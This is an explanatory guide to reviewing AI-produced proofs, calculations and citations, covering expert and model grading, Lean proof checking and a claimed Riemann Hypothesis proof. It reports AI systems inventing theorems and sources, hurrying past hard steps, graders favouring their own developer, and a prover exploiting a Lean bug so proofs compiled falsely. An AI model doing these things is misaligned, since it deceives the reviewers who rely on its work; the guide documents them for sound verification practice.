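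The organisers tightened the procedure for the next round. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe running four AI systems themselves on ten new problems and recruiting 30 specialists to mark the 39 solutions. Harvard FAS reports that they turned down offers to test companies' most advanced internal models, so the results concern systems that the public could also use. Each solution was given a random animal name and sent to two or three referees, who chose one of four grades: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions, or reject. In borderline cases, referees were to choose minor revisions if they were so confident that a competent mathematician could fix the error that nobody would need to check the correction. Bad writing or missing citations could not push a correct proof below that grade.

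This scale measures the cost of repair, which is closer to what a reviewer wants than a mark out of seven. (It is also blunter. B and C would probably both get minor revisions, since anyone who knows the formula can fix either of them.)

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed on five of the ten problems, where a pass means either of the top two grades. On a geometry problem that it failed, it quoted a theorem from an earlier paper by the mathematician who had set the problem, and deduced the result in a few easy steps. The paper contains no such theorem. The model had invented it, and it was essentially the statement the model was supposed to prove. Although the deduction was valid, the derivation was worthless because its one important premise was made up. SQA's rule about difficulty fits this case well, since the invented theorem left almost nothing to prove.

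On another problem, about a randomly disturbed heat equation, the same model claimed a complete proof. It cited a published result as holding everywhere, and the rest of the argument depended on that. The result holds only "almost everywhere", meaning that exceptions are possible but have probability zero. Abouzaid and colleagues remark that a non-expert would find this error hard to isolate, so a reviewer outside the field would most likely have passed the proof.

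The referees noticed that, across the solutions, the systems tended to explain routine steps in meticulous detail and hurry past the hardest ones, sometimes with a reference to "standard arguments". An experienced examiner will recognise this from weak students' work. It is more dangerous in a model's answer, because the careful routine passages make the whole answer look rigorous.

Experts don't always agree. The referees of one Second Batch solution debated whether a gap called for major revisions or rejection, and the editors had to settle on a single verdict. *RMA* (2026), a study of a system for research mathematics, had experts mark solutions to the first batch. It recorded a solution as correct only if every expert assigned to it said it was correct, as incorrect only if every expert rejected it, and as inconclusive otherwise. This is the better practice for a reviewer who has to report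 to somebody else, because the reader ought to know when specialists disagree.

In October 2026, thirty reviewers marked a third batch of ten problems. First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved seven of them, for a total of $36. ProofCouncil, a system built by academics that calls Astra and other models many times, solved nine for $1,888. The reviewers scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, so a badly written proof was no longer confused with a wrong one. They could also give negative scores, so that leaving a problem unanswered would score better than answering it wrongly. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) reports that one system, Anthropic's Siege, did leave some problems unanswered.

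Astra's seven out of ten is an impressive result on unpublished research problems, but a customer who asked for ten such proofs would have had to work out which three to discard.

Mathematicians usually agree on what counts as an error, but empirical research leaves more room for disagreement. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave research questions from unpublished machine-learning papers to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 and had the original authors judge the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected the research in both cases. Two cases are very few, and authors may be hard on work that departs from their own. Still, nobody is better placed than they are to notice when an experiment runs properly but doesn't answer the question.

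Expert marking is also slow. In the third batch, thirty specialists met for two days to mark at most fifty solutions. That same week, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical preprints covering 372 open problems. At that pace, thirty specialists would need about fifteen days to mark one proof for each problem. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted three withdrawn proofs and fourteen repaired ones four days after the release. They note that repairs are normal in mathematics at this level. About 42% of the results came with a formal proof that a computer can check, which leaves the rest for human readers.

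### What automated graders miss

In 2025, Petrov and colleagues tried having models do the marking. They gave each of three models the marking scheme, a verified solution and an example of a marked script. Two of them, o3-mini and Claude 3.7, inflated the scores by up to 22 times. They also ranked the models they were marking in the wrong order. The human markers gave 1.2 points out of 42 to a model called QwQ, while o3-mini gave it 23.8, its highest score for any model. QwQ tended to write simple solutions, which may have been easier for o3-mini to follow.

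The third grader, o4-mini, came much closer to the human marks. But compared with the human markers, it was 41.3% more generous to solutions from models made by OpenAI, its own developer, than to the rest. A reviewer who uses a model as a grader should therefore choose one from a different developer than the model being graded, and first test it on answers that people have already marked.

Newer graders are much better. *SnapJudge* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on proofs from papers withdrawn from a machine-learning conference after reviewers found a flaw, and on control proofs that reviewers had described as correct. The model scored the severity of each proof's defects from 0 to 10. In a random pair of one flawed proof and one control, the flawed proof got the worse score with probability 0.81, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The scores are useful for deciding which proofs to read first, but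 they would still put about one pair in five in the wrong order.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a test in which eleven models refereed 200 papers with 717 known issues. GPT-6 Astra, the best of them, found 77.4% of the issues but described only 42.0% exactly right. It found every issue in 46% of the papers, but found them all with the correct severity and description in only 12%.

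Using several graders helps less than one might hope, because they evidently miss many of the same issues. Together the eleven models found 90% of the issues and missed 72. They were worst at finding overclaims, which are claims in a paper's text that go beyond what its mathematics supports. The average model found 35% of these. If each model had independently missed 65% of them, about one of the 131 overclaims would have been missed by all eleven (131 × 0.65^11 ≈ 1.1), but 21 were. Agreement between several graders is therefore much weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

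The same kind of error is easy to make with the growth rate. Suppose derivation A ends, "Revenue therefore grew steadily at 14.3% a year." The calculation is correct, but it uses only the first and last figures, so it can't show that growth was steady. Revenue might have fallen in 2023 and jumped in 2025. Someone marking only the formula and the arithmetic would give A full marks, even though the concluding sentence is the part a board of directors would remember.

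A derivation can also be a good proof of the wrong statement. One system in the Second Batch proved a weaker theorem than the one in the question. Derivation C has a similar problem, since it correctly calculates growth from 2020 to 2025 when the question asked for something else. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) adds a separate step in which a model compares what the proof establishes with the original problem before anyone checks the argument. A human marker can do the same in a minute by writing down what the last line proves and comparing it with the question.

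The same paper took its test material from the First Proof referee reports. Of its 16 proofs, 13 are flawed, so a grader that rejected every proof without reading it would agree with the referees 81% of the time. Because agreement with experts can mislead in this way, a reviewer should ask how many flawed derivations the grader caught and how many sound ones it wrongly rejected.

What a developer can claim depends heavily on who does the marking. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, report that a model judged their system Ansatz to have passed on all ten Second Batch problems, one of them with a partial result. The passes include the geometry problem on which, according to the human referees, none of the four systems in the original test had made substantial progress. Ansatz may well have found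 a proof, since it had more time to search. Jiang and colleagues say openly that these outcomes differ from expert validation, but a reader who sees only "ten out of ten" would not know it.

Automated marking can also go wrong for technical reasons. In one run described in *Viva La Vida* (2026), three models reviewed a proof attempt. Two found real mathematical faults. The third returned a technical error, which the software stored as a rejection, so the verdict appeared unanimous. The proof was wrong anyway, but a dropped connection could have counted as a mathematical objection to a correct one. A reviewer should keep the full text of every automated review, not just the verdict. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) goes further and publishes the human and model verdicts on each submission side by side.

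An automated grader is most useful as a source of specific criticisms. SnapJudge's instructions require the grader to quote the exact words of the proof that contain each defect. A person can check such a criticism far faster than they could find the defect themselves, and can reject it if it is wrong.

A clean report is less reliable than a report of a flaw. Suppose half the derivations in a batch contain one flaw each, and a grader finds 77% of flaws and never raises a false alarm. Out of 100 derivations, the grader will pass 50 sound ones and about 11 flawed ones, so nearly one clean report in five is wrong. A marker with limited time should search the derivations that passed for "trivial", "clearly" and "by standard arguments", and ask first for the steps missing at those points.

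## Having a machine check the argument

A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from stated axioms. It gives the same result every time, and it doesn't let a proof skip steps with a phrase like "by standard arguments". But someone first has to translate both the claim and the argument into a formal language.

Until recently, that translation was the main obstacle. Floris van Doorn, a mathematician in Bonn, says in Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* that formalising one page of a textbook took days or even weeks, even with all the definitions already in the computer. Language models have since taken over much of the work. Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, noted that mathematicians who barely know Lean, the formal language used in most of the cases below, can often get a model to convert their proofs. A reviewer who receives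 a model's proof may also receive a formal version, and needs to know how far to rely on it.

### How Lean checks a proof

Microsoft developed Lean in the early 2010s to verify that software worked as intended, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, and mathematicians took it up later. The growth-rate answer is simple enough to show how it works. If revenue of $240m grows at 14.3% for four years, it should end up no higher than $410m. In Lean:

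```
theorem rate_at_least_14_3 :
    240 * 1143^4 ≤ 410 * 1000^4 := by
  decide
```

- `theorem` introduces a statement that comes with a proof. `rate_at_least_14_3` is only a label, and the author could have chosen any other.
- The colon marks the start of the statement.
- `*` means "times", `^4` means "to the fourth power" and `≤` means "is less than or equal to". Lean reads these numerals as whole numbers, so both sides of 240 × 1.143^4 ≤ 410 have been multiplied by 1000^4 to remove the decimals.
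- `:=` separates the statement from its proof.
- `by` means that the proof will take the form of commands, which Lean users call tactics.
- `decide` is a tactic that calculates whether the statement is true and, if it is, builds a proof.

Changing 1143 to 1144 causes an error, because growth of 14.4% would take revenue to about $411m. Together, the two results show that the rate is between 14.3% and 14.4%.

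The tactic produces a detailed proof, which Lean passes to the kernel, a small program that checks each step. Lean treats a statement as a type, which describes what would count as a proof of it, and a proof as an object of that type. For example, a proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. If someone applies the function to a proof of C, the types don't match and the kernel rejects the step. As long as the kernel works correctly, it will reject a bad proof, even if a tactic has a bug or a language model wrote the whole file by guesswork.

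But the kernel has no information about the firm. Derivation C, which started from the wrong year, amounts to 210 × 1.143^5 ≤ 410. Derivation B, which counted one period too many, amounts to 240 × 1.113^5 ≤ 410. Both inequalities are true, so Lean would accept all three derivations.

### What the reviewer still has to check

The fact that a proof compiles in Lean can be strong or weak evidence that it is correct. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit weaknesses in the software. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. A model trained to produce files that compile can learn to exploit a bug as easily as it learns mathematics. In the discussion that Rute started, a participant recalls that some published proofs by DeepSeek's prover relied on a bug in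 an old version of Lean. When a search for the next step failed, the software could fill the gap with a placeholder and give no warning.

| Check | How to do it | What it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Does the whole project compile? | Run `lake build`, and confirm that the build includes the file with the main theorem | Broken code, or a proof that Lean never looked at |
| Does it contain placeholders? | Run `#print axioms` on the theorem and look for `sorryAx` | Missing steps, including those in other files |
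| Does it add axioms? | In the same list, allow only `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound` | Extra assumptions, possibly including the conclusion itself |
| Does it rely on the compiler? | Look in the same list for `Lean.trustCompiler` or names containing `native_decide` | Calculations that the kernel did not repeat |
| Does it survive a check outside the author's project? | Run a separate checker, such as comparator | Tampering with Lean itself |
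| Does the formal statement match the claim? | Read it, with an expert if necessary | A valid proof of something else |

The placeholder is the word `sorry`, which lets an author leave a step for later. Lean's editor can show a theorem as proved even when an earlier result it depends on contains `sorry`, so the list of axioms is more reliable than the editor's tick marks.

The three permitted axioms are standard. The first treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. `Classical.choice` allows a proof to pick an object from any collection known not to be empty, and `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as one, as they do with 1/2 and 2/4. An author can add any other axiom, true or false. Rute wouldn't rule out added axioms, since a proof may depend on an earlier result that is too hard to formalise, but says that each one makes a proof "twice as hard to trust".

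Lean can run a long calculation as ordinary compiled code and accept the result. This is faster, but it also requires trusting that the compiler and its libraries have no relevant errors. Separate checkers can't confirm these proofs because they have no access to the compiler. According to documentation from Axiom Math, the names of the relevant axioms changed with Lean 4.29, so a script that searches only for the old name could miss them.

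The kernel itself can have bugs. One was found in May 2025 during work on lean4lean, a second kernel, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. *Lean4Lean* (2024) explains that an advantage of writing a kernel in Lean is that people can formally prove things about it. Other kernels are written in other programming languages, and slides from Lean (2026) point out that a disagreement between two kernels exposes a bug that neither would reveal alone.

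Comparator offers the strongest protection against tampering. The reviewer writes the theorem statement in a separate file and gives comparator both this file and the submitted proof. Comparator builds the proof in a sandbox, an isolated area where hostile code can do no harm, and exports it as plain data. It then runs the data through the kernel and checks that the theorem matches the one in the reviewer's file, though the reviewer still has to write the right statement.

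That last requirement is the only one on the list that calls for knowledge of the subject. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can write a complicated statement, name it "TheRiemannHypothesis" and prove it, even though it isn't the Riemann hypothesis. An author can even redefine the whole numbers. For famous problems, Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, provides statements that its maintainers have checked, but most reviewers have no such help. Timothy Chow, who took part in the same discussion as Rute, thinks it is much harder to confirm that a formal theorem matches an ordinary lemma in a preprint, even when the author cooperates.

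### Erdős problem 124

A mismatch can also arise without deceit, before anyone opens Lean. In November 2025 the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave Aristotle, an AI prover built by the company Harmonic, a formal version of problem 124 from a catalogue of questions posed by Paul Erdős. Aristotle returned a valid Lean proof within hours, and people soon announced that it had solved a problem that had been open for almost 30 years.

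The problem concerns whole numbers d₁, d₂, …, dᵣ, each at least 3, for which 1/(d₁ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1) is at least 1. The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. For these three, the question is whether every sufficiently large whole number can be written as a sum of powers of 3, 4 and 7, using each power of each number at most once.

The answer depends heavily on whether 1 counts as a power (3⁰, 4⁰ and 7⁰ all equal 1). If it does, the proof is short:

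1. List all the powers in order of size: 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49 and so on.
2. By a known result, Brown's criterion, sums from such a list produce every whole number if the list starts with 1 and no entry exceeds the total of the earlier entries by more than 1.
3. Take any entry x. For each of the chosen numbers d, the powers of d below x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1).
4. Add these totals for all the chosen numbers. Because the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, the result is at least x − 1, and the criterion holds.

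Erdős and three co-authors had published a harder version in 1996, in which the powers start higher, excluding 1, and the chosen numbers have no common factor. The list for 3, 4 and 7 then begins with 3, so the short argument fails. Erdős left out the restriction in two other papers, and Aristotle solved the version without it, but the harder question remained open.

This proof would have passed every check in the table except the last, and a Lean expert who compared the formal statement with Erdős's words in those two papers might also have accepted it. Only someone who knew the intended problem could have seen the mistake.

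### The Riemann Hypothesis

A year later, mathematicians checked a far larger proof, and this time the statement was the part least in doubt. The Riemann Hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, a function on the complex numbers closely tied to the distribution of primes. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note saying that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. He released a Lean library of about 17 million lines in 175,187 files, but no readable version of the proof. In the note he admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he wrote that his own summary of those parts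 "might make zero sense" and that the Lean code should settle any doubt.

For an earlier result on the zeta function, Anthropic had two mathematicians, one of them Alpöge, study Claude's argument while Claude and another employee produced a formal proof, which passed comparator. In November, by contrast, the formal proof came first, and a human referee had almost nothing to read.

The outside checks began that day. A reviewer could follow the same order with a smaller proof.

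*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper, had already described Mathlib's formal version of the Riemann hypothesis. In this version, if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The statement excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there. A function in Lean must return something for every input, so Mathlib supplies a stand-in. According to unwire.hk, verifiers used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched this definition. Since the definition existed before the proof, nobody could have adjusted it to make the problem easier.

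Dozens of people compiled the library without errors, according to unwire.hk. One of them, MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, published a log of his checks. Eisenstadt and Metz report in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* that he told Bloomberg he had also seen at least three successful verifications by other professional mathematicians.

Sutherland found that the five main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. A hidden assumption equivalent to the hypothesis would have appeared as an additional axiom.

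**Other checkers.** Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that a checker called nanoda accepted the proof in 27 minutes and 42 seconds, and another, con-leche, took 3 minutes and 15 seconds. With lean4lean, five of the 175,187 files at first hit a limit on the number of steps, and passed after Sutherland raised it. He also examined whether the theorem could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis. This is a good extra test of the statement, because a faulty definition would probably cause problems in those proofs.

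On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities issued a joint statement certifying that "both the statement and the proof" of the hypothesis were correct. The Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed it. Mint (2026) reports that the verifiers worked on an exported copy that contained no running code, so nothing hidden in Alpöge's files could interfere with the checkers. Two of the checkers also came with formal proofs that they could not accept an incorrect proof.

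According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at the same time. This is nearly right, but the checkers also share some assumptions that running more of them doesn't test, including the soundness of Lean's logic and the correctness of Mathlib's definition. Mathematicians had examined both for years before Alpöge's release, so an error in either looks very unlikely.

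Some checks were still running after the certificate appeared. iXBT's *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that on 22 November Sutherland was still waiting for the official kernel to finish checking the complete export, although it had already replayed the files one by one. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo later repeated the checks and found no errors.

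Alpöge works for Anthropic, which had floated on the stock market that same week, so people had reason to be wary of his announcement. But the formal checks would have given the same result whoever had submitted the file. Another proof, announced hours later, shows how much formal checking helps. The Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil released the news of a 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI, and mathematicians were still working through it after they had certified Alpöge's 17 million lines.

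### What the certificate covers

The joint statement certifies the original Riemann Hypothesis. Alpöge also claimed a generalised version, which extends the hypothesis to related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. Sutherland's checks also cover that claim, but not the even broader versions that mathematicians have proposed for other functions.

None of this explains the proof. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, said that no human yet fully understood it, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). No journal had published a complete readable account by December. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London told WIRED Japan's *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している* that mathematicians working together might shorten it to under 10,000 pages, or perhaps under 1,000. They want a shorter version because understanding the method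 could lead to further results, whereas the certificate establishes only that the theorem is true.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Its president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules came from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute had not decided what to do, according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*.

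As with Schmitt's paper, a valid proof doesn't establish who found it, and the account of Claude overtaking Alpöge near the end comes from Alpöge. Such claims are much harder to check than the proof. For example, newspapers widely repeated a figure from his note, that a written version would run to 250,000 pages, and three days later he said the number was a joke. No outsider could have checked it, although anyone with the archive could count the lines of Lean.

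Most mathematics from closed models reaches reviewers only partly formalised. When OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in October 2026, fewer than half of the results came with formal proofs, and the company warned that the rest could contain errors. A reviewer should separate the two groups. For the formalised results, most of the remaining work is comparing the formal statements with those in the manuscripts. The others need a referee who can follow the argument, which is sometimes easier than it looks. One of OpenAI's papers took 49 pages to prove a weaker relative of the Riemann Hypothesis, and Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* reports that Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University soon reduced the argument to half a page.

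### Running the numbers again

Few people will ever ask a model for a formal proof, but a computer can also check parts of the forecasts, budgets and scripts they do ask for.

If the model ran code, the reviewer can rerun it to confirm that it produces the reported figure, but the rerun will repeat any mistakes in the code. A script based on derivation C, for example, will return 14.3% every time. It is better to recompute the answer from the question, preferably by a different method, such as growing $240m at the stated rate for four years.

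A reviewer can change one input in a spreadsheet and see which results change. For example, changing 2021 revenue to $250m should lower the growth rate to 13.2%. In a sheet based on derivation C, the growth rate stays the same because C never uses the 2021 figure. A reviewer can use the same test to find numbers that somebody typed over a formula.

A well-known case in economics shows the limits of recomputation. In 2010 Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that economies with public debt above 90% of national income shrank by 0.1% a year on average. Three years later, Thomas Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin recalculated the average from the original spreadsheet and got growth of 2.2%. The best-known error, a formula that left out five countries, accounted for only about 0.3 percentage points of the difference. Most of the rest came from the economists' choices about which years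 of data to include and how to weight the countries, and a computer can run the calculation with any of those choices.

Programmers test code by running it on inputs for which they already know the answer. A test of code that calculates annual growth might supply revenue of 100 in 2021 and 121 in 2023. The answer should be 10%, but code that counts three years instead of two will return 6.6%. Tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. They are also weaker if the same model wrote both the code and the tests, since a model that miscounts the years in the code may well miscount them in the tests. A formal proof can cover every possible input, but somebody still has to state correctly what the code should do.

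Checking units takes little effort and catches some serious mistakes. Suppose a drug's dose is 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight and the patient weighs 70 kilograms. The kilograms cancel, leaving 350 milligrams. If the record gives the weight as 154 pounds and the model multiplies 5 by 154, it gets 770. Software that keeps track of units will reject the calculation, because kilograms and pounds don't cancel.

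### Why most arguments resist formal checking

A unit check cannot establish whether the patient should take the drug. One difficulty is that medical conclusions change as new facts arrive. "This patient has a bacterial infection that penicillin cures, so prescribe penicillin" is a good argument until somebody learns that the patient is allergic. In Lean, by contrast, adding a premise never invalidates a theorem. One can add exceptions to the rule ("unless the patient is allergic, or takes a drug that interacts with it, or…"), but nobody can list them all. The premises are also usually only probable, and they come from trials on people who may differ from this patient.

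Law looks more promising because it consists of written rules, and some of them work well as code. A program can calculate income tax or check whether someone filed an appeal within 28 days. Words such as "reasonable" are harder to encode. Suppose a model argues that a landlord took reasonable care because he inspected the stairs twice a year. A checker can confirm that the conclusion follows from the premise that two inspections a year are reasonable care. But the parties are in court because they disagree about that premise, so writing it into Lean as an axiom would decide the case in the landlord's favor.

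Historical arguments depend on evidence that is incomplete and sometimes false. A model might argue that a minister knew of a plan because a memo describing it reached his office in March. Software can check that March came before the April meeting at which he denied knowing anything, but it can't check whether he read the memo. Judging that depends on his habits, his staff and which papers survive, and one newly discovered letter could change the answer.

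## Checking citations and whether the sources were used

A model's answer often depends on documents. A proof checker can't verify whether a premise about the world is true, so a reviewer has to open the documents and read them. Citations are supposed to help the reviewer do this quickly.

Suppose that, instead of supplying the revenue figures, the user lets the model look them up. Its answer is that revenue grew from $210m in 2021 to $410m in 2025, or 18.2% a year, and it cites the firm's annual report for 2020 as the source of the first figure. The arithmetic is correct, the report is real, and $210m appears in it, but as the revenue for 2020. Revenue in 2021 was $240m, so the correct growth rate is still 14.3% a year.

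### Five checks in order

The first thing to check is whether the source exists. Searching for the document itself, in a library catalogue or a regulator's database of company filings, is safer than relying on the link. A dead link may only mean that the page has moved, and a web archive may hold a copy, but models also invent plausible addresses. The EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study in which public broadcasters examined how four AI assistants answer questions about the news, describes links from ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini to pages that did not exist, including some on the broadcasters' own sites. NRK, Norway's public broadcaster, feared that readers would think it had removed articles without explanation.

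The next step is to open the link. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini named a Radio France segment as its source, but the link went to a video from the British newspaper The Telegraph. The video contained none of the information in the answer. A link to the wrong source can still support the claim. In *Prompt matters*, a study of chatbots' answers about a urological condition, the reviewers had a separate category for links that led to a different source from the one named but still contained the information. In that case, the reference needs correcting, but the claim can stay. A link to a site's front page is nearly useless because the contents may change within hours.

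Comparing the passage with the claim takes longer. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) tested a claim by putting "according to the cited pages" in front of it and asking whether an ordinary reader would agree. The growth-rate answer fails this test because the $210m is in the column for 2020. A reviewer who searches the report for "210" and stops at the first match will miss this.

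A source doesn't support a claim about something it never mentions. Perplexity found nothing about Musk's salute on the website of the Georgian broadcaster GPB, and concluded that, according to the site, he had not given one.

A passage can support a claim and still be a poor source for it. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, treats source quality separately from support, and lists study design, date, population and institutional authority among the things to check. A firm's annual report is a poor source for the claim that the firm leads its market but a good one for that year's revenue, though the firm may have restated the figure since. The broadcasters found that Gemini cited an eBay listing in an answer about Chinese exports, and that Perplexity presented a satirical column about Tesla owners as fact.

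The last check is to mark every claim in the answer that has no citation. In the growth-rate answer, the $410m has none. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, give the example of a question about how long Gabby, a character in the novel *The Choice*, spends in a coma. The answer has unhelpful citations on the word "novel" and on the title, but none on "three months". Uncited claims are easy to overlook when there are plenty of citations nearby. In an answer about Vladimir Putin, Perplexity named five of his children without a source, and the evaluator thought readers might assume the information came from the Canadian broadcaster CBC, which the answer cited further down.

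A long source list doesn't show that the sources were used. When asked how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, Perplexity listed 19 sources but referred to only three of them. Journalists at the Finnish broadcaster Yle used the term "ceremonial citations" for references that only create an impression of research.

### Citation recall and citation precision

Liu, Zhang and Liang defined two measures that later studies have used in various forms. Citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to.

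Suppose an answer has 10 claims and 12 citations. A reviewer finds that the citations fully support 6 of the claims, so recall is 6/10, or 60%. The reviewer also finds that 9 of the 12 citations support their claims, so precision is 9/12, or 75%. An uncited claim lowers recall but does not affect precision.

Some citations support only part of a claim. For example, "Revenue rose from $240m in 2021 to $410m in 2025" might cite two annual reports, each containing one of the figures. Together they support the whole claim, so both count towards precision. The reports would stop counting if the claim also cited a page that contained both figures.

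It is easy to do well on one measure alone. A system that attached fifty pages to every sentence would probably have high recall, and a system that cited one page in the whole answer, correctly, would have 100% precision. Liu, Zhang and Liang therefore also report the harmonic mean of the two, which is closer to the lower figure:

F₁ = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 67%.

The scores depend on what counts as one claim. Suppose a sentence gives the 2021 revenue, the 2025 revenue and the reason for the growth, and its sources support the two figures but not the reason. Recall is zero if the unit is the sentence, as in Liu, Zhang and Liang's study, but 67% if the reviewer splits the sentence into three claims. You can't compare percentages from two studies without knowing how each one divided the text.

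Both measures also give every claim equal weight. An answer can have 90% recall even if its one unsupported claim is the figure the user asked for. A claim copied from a mistaken web page also counts as fully supported, because the measures only compare the answer with its sources.

### Where citations come from

The kinds of error to expect depend on how the citation got into the answer.

A model without a search tool writes references as it writes everything else, one likely token after another, so it can produce a plausible title and web address for a report that nobody wrote. In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references* (2024), models without web access gave valid addresses only 40% to 70% of the time. Those models are long out of date, but a newer model that writes references from memory can't look them up either.

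In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches the web or a store of documents and puts the passages it finds into the model's prompt. The model then writes an answer with citations. The software can reject any citation that doesn't match a retrieved document, which rules out invented sources. This check doesn't stop the model from citing the wrong document or misreading the right one.

The third method adds citations after the model has written its answer. A second search looks for pages that agree with each sentence. The pages exist, but the model did not use them to produce the answer. This method also favours whatever the model has already written, because a search for pages that agree with a false claim will often find one.

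| Origin of the citation | Can the source be invented? | Can the passage fail to support the claim? | Could the source have influenced the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's memory | Yes | Yes | Only through training |
| A retrieved passage, attached during writing | No, if the software checks each citation against the retrieved documents | Yes | Yes, but there is no guarantee that it did |
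| A search after the answer is finished | No, if the search supplies the reference | Yes | No |

Systems with search don't always include that check. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that between 3% and 13% of the web addresses from commercial models and research agents were fabricated. A research agent runs many searches before writing a long report, and it may well generate some of the addresses itself. In the 2024 tests, by contrast, the search-enabled model invented no addresses, and Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors*, an article on an early version of the same research, had concluded that retrieval eliminated the problem.

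Exact quotations make the third check much faster if software copies them from the retrieved document, because the reviewer then knows that the document contains those words. A quotation that the model types itself may not match the source. In an answer about a strike by Birmingham's refuse collectors, Perplexity changed "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" in a quotation from a union leader. The same answer contained two quotations that the BBC could not find anywhere. A text search of the source reveals both kinds of error in seconds.

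Even an exact quotation may not support the claim. "Revenue for the year was $210m" could be copied word for word from the 2020 report but cited for a claim about another year. The reviewer has to read enough of the surrounding page to see which year the sentence refers to.

### How often citations fail

Liu, Zhang and Liang ran the first large test in February and March 2023. They put 1,450 queries to each of four search products, Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat, and had 34 people judge the answers. On average, citation recall was 51.5% and citation precision was 74.5%. Products whose answers people found more useful tended to have less precise citations (a correlation of −0.96, but from only four products). They suspected that some products copied closely from the pages they cited, which keeps the citations accurate but often doesn't answer the question.

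These results are old, but they showed that fluent answers with numbered references could lack full support for nearly half their sentences. Later researchers found the same pattern in fields where it matters more.

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SourceCheckup, an automated system for testing medical answers. The system has a model write questions, collects answers with sources, splits each answer into separate statements, and has a model check every statement against the sources. The study covered seven models, 800 questions and about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of the answers were not fully supported, and sources sometimes contradicted the answers that cited them. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of the statements were unsupported, and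 nearly half the answers contained at least one such statement.

Automated checkers also make mistakes. In the 2024 paper, SourceCheckup agreed with the consensus of three doctors 88% of the time. This is good enough for comparing bad systems, but it becomes a problem as the systems improve. Suppose the checker is right 88% of the time on both supported and unsupported claims, and that 100 out of 1,000 claims are unsupported. It will correctly flag 88 unsupported claims, but also wrongly flag 108 of the 900 supported ones. More than half of the flags are false alarms, and the measured rate of unsupported claims is 19.6% when the true rate is 10%. On the same assumption about the checker's accuracy, a measured rate of 30%, like GPT-4o's, would correspond to a true rate of about 24%.

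The claims that pass are much more likely to be supported. In this example, the checker passes 804 claims, and only 12 of them are unsupported. A reviewer with a long report could run the checker first, read every flagged claim, and sample the rest, paying particular attention to any claim that the conclusion depends on.

For a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions from their audiences to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They did this in 14 languages in May and June 2025. Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Sourcing problems were the most common, with significant ones in 31% of answers, compared with 20% for accuracy.

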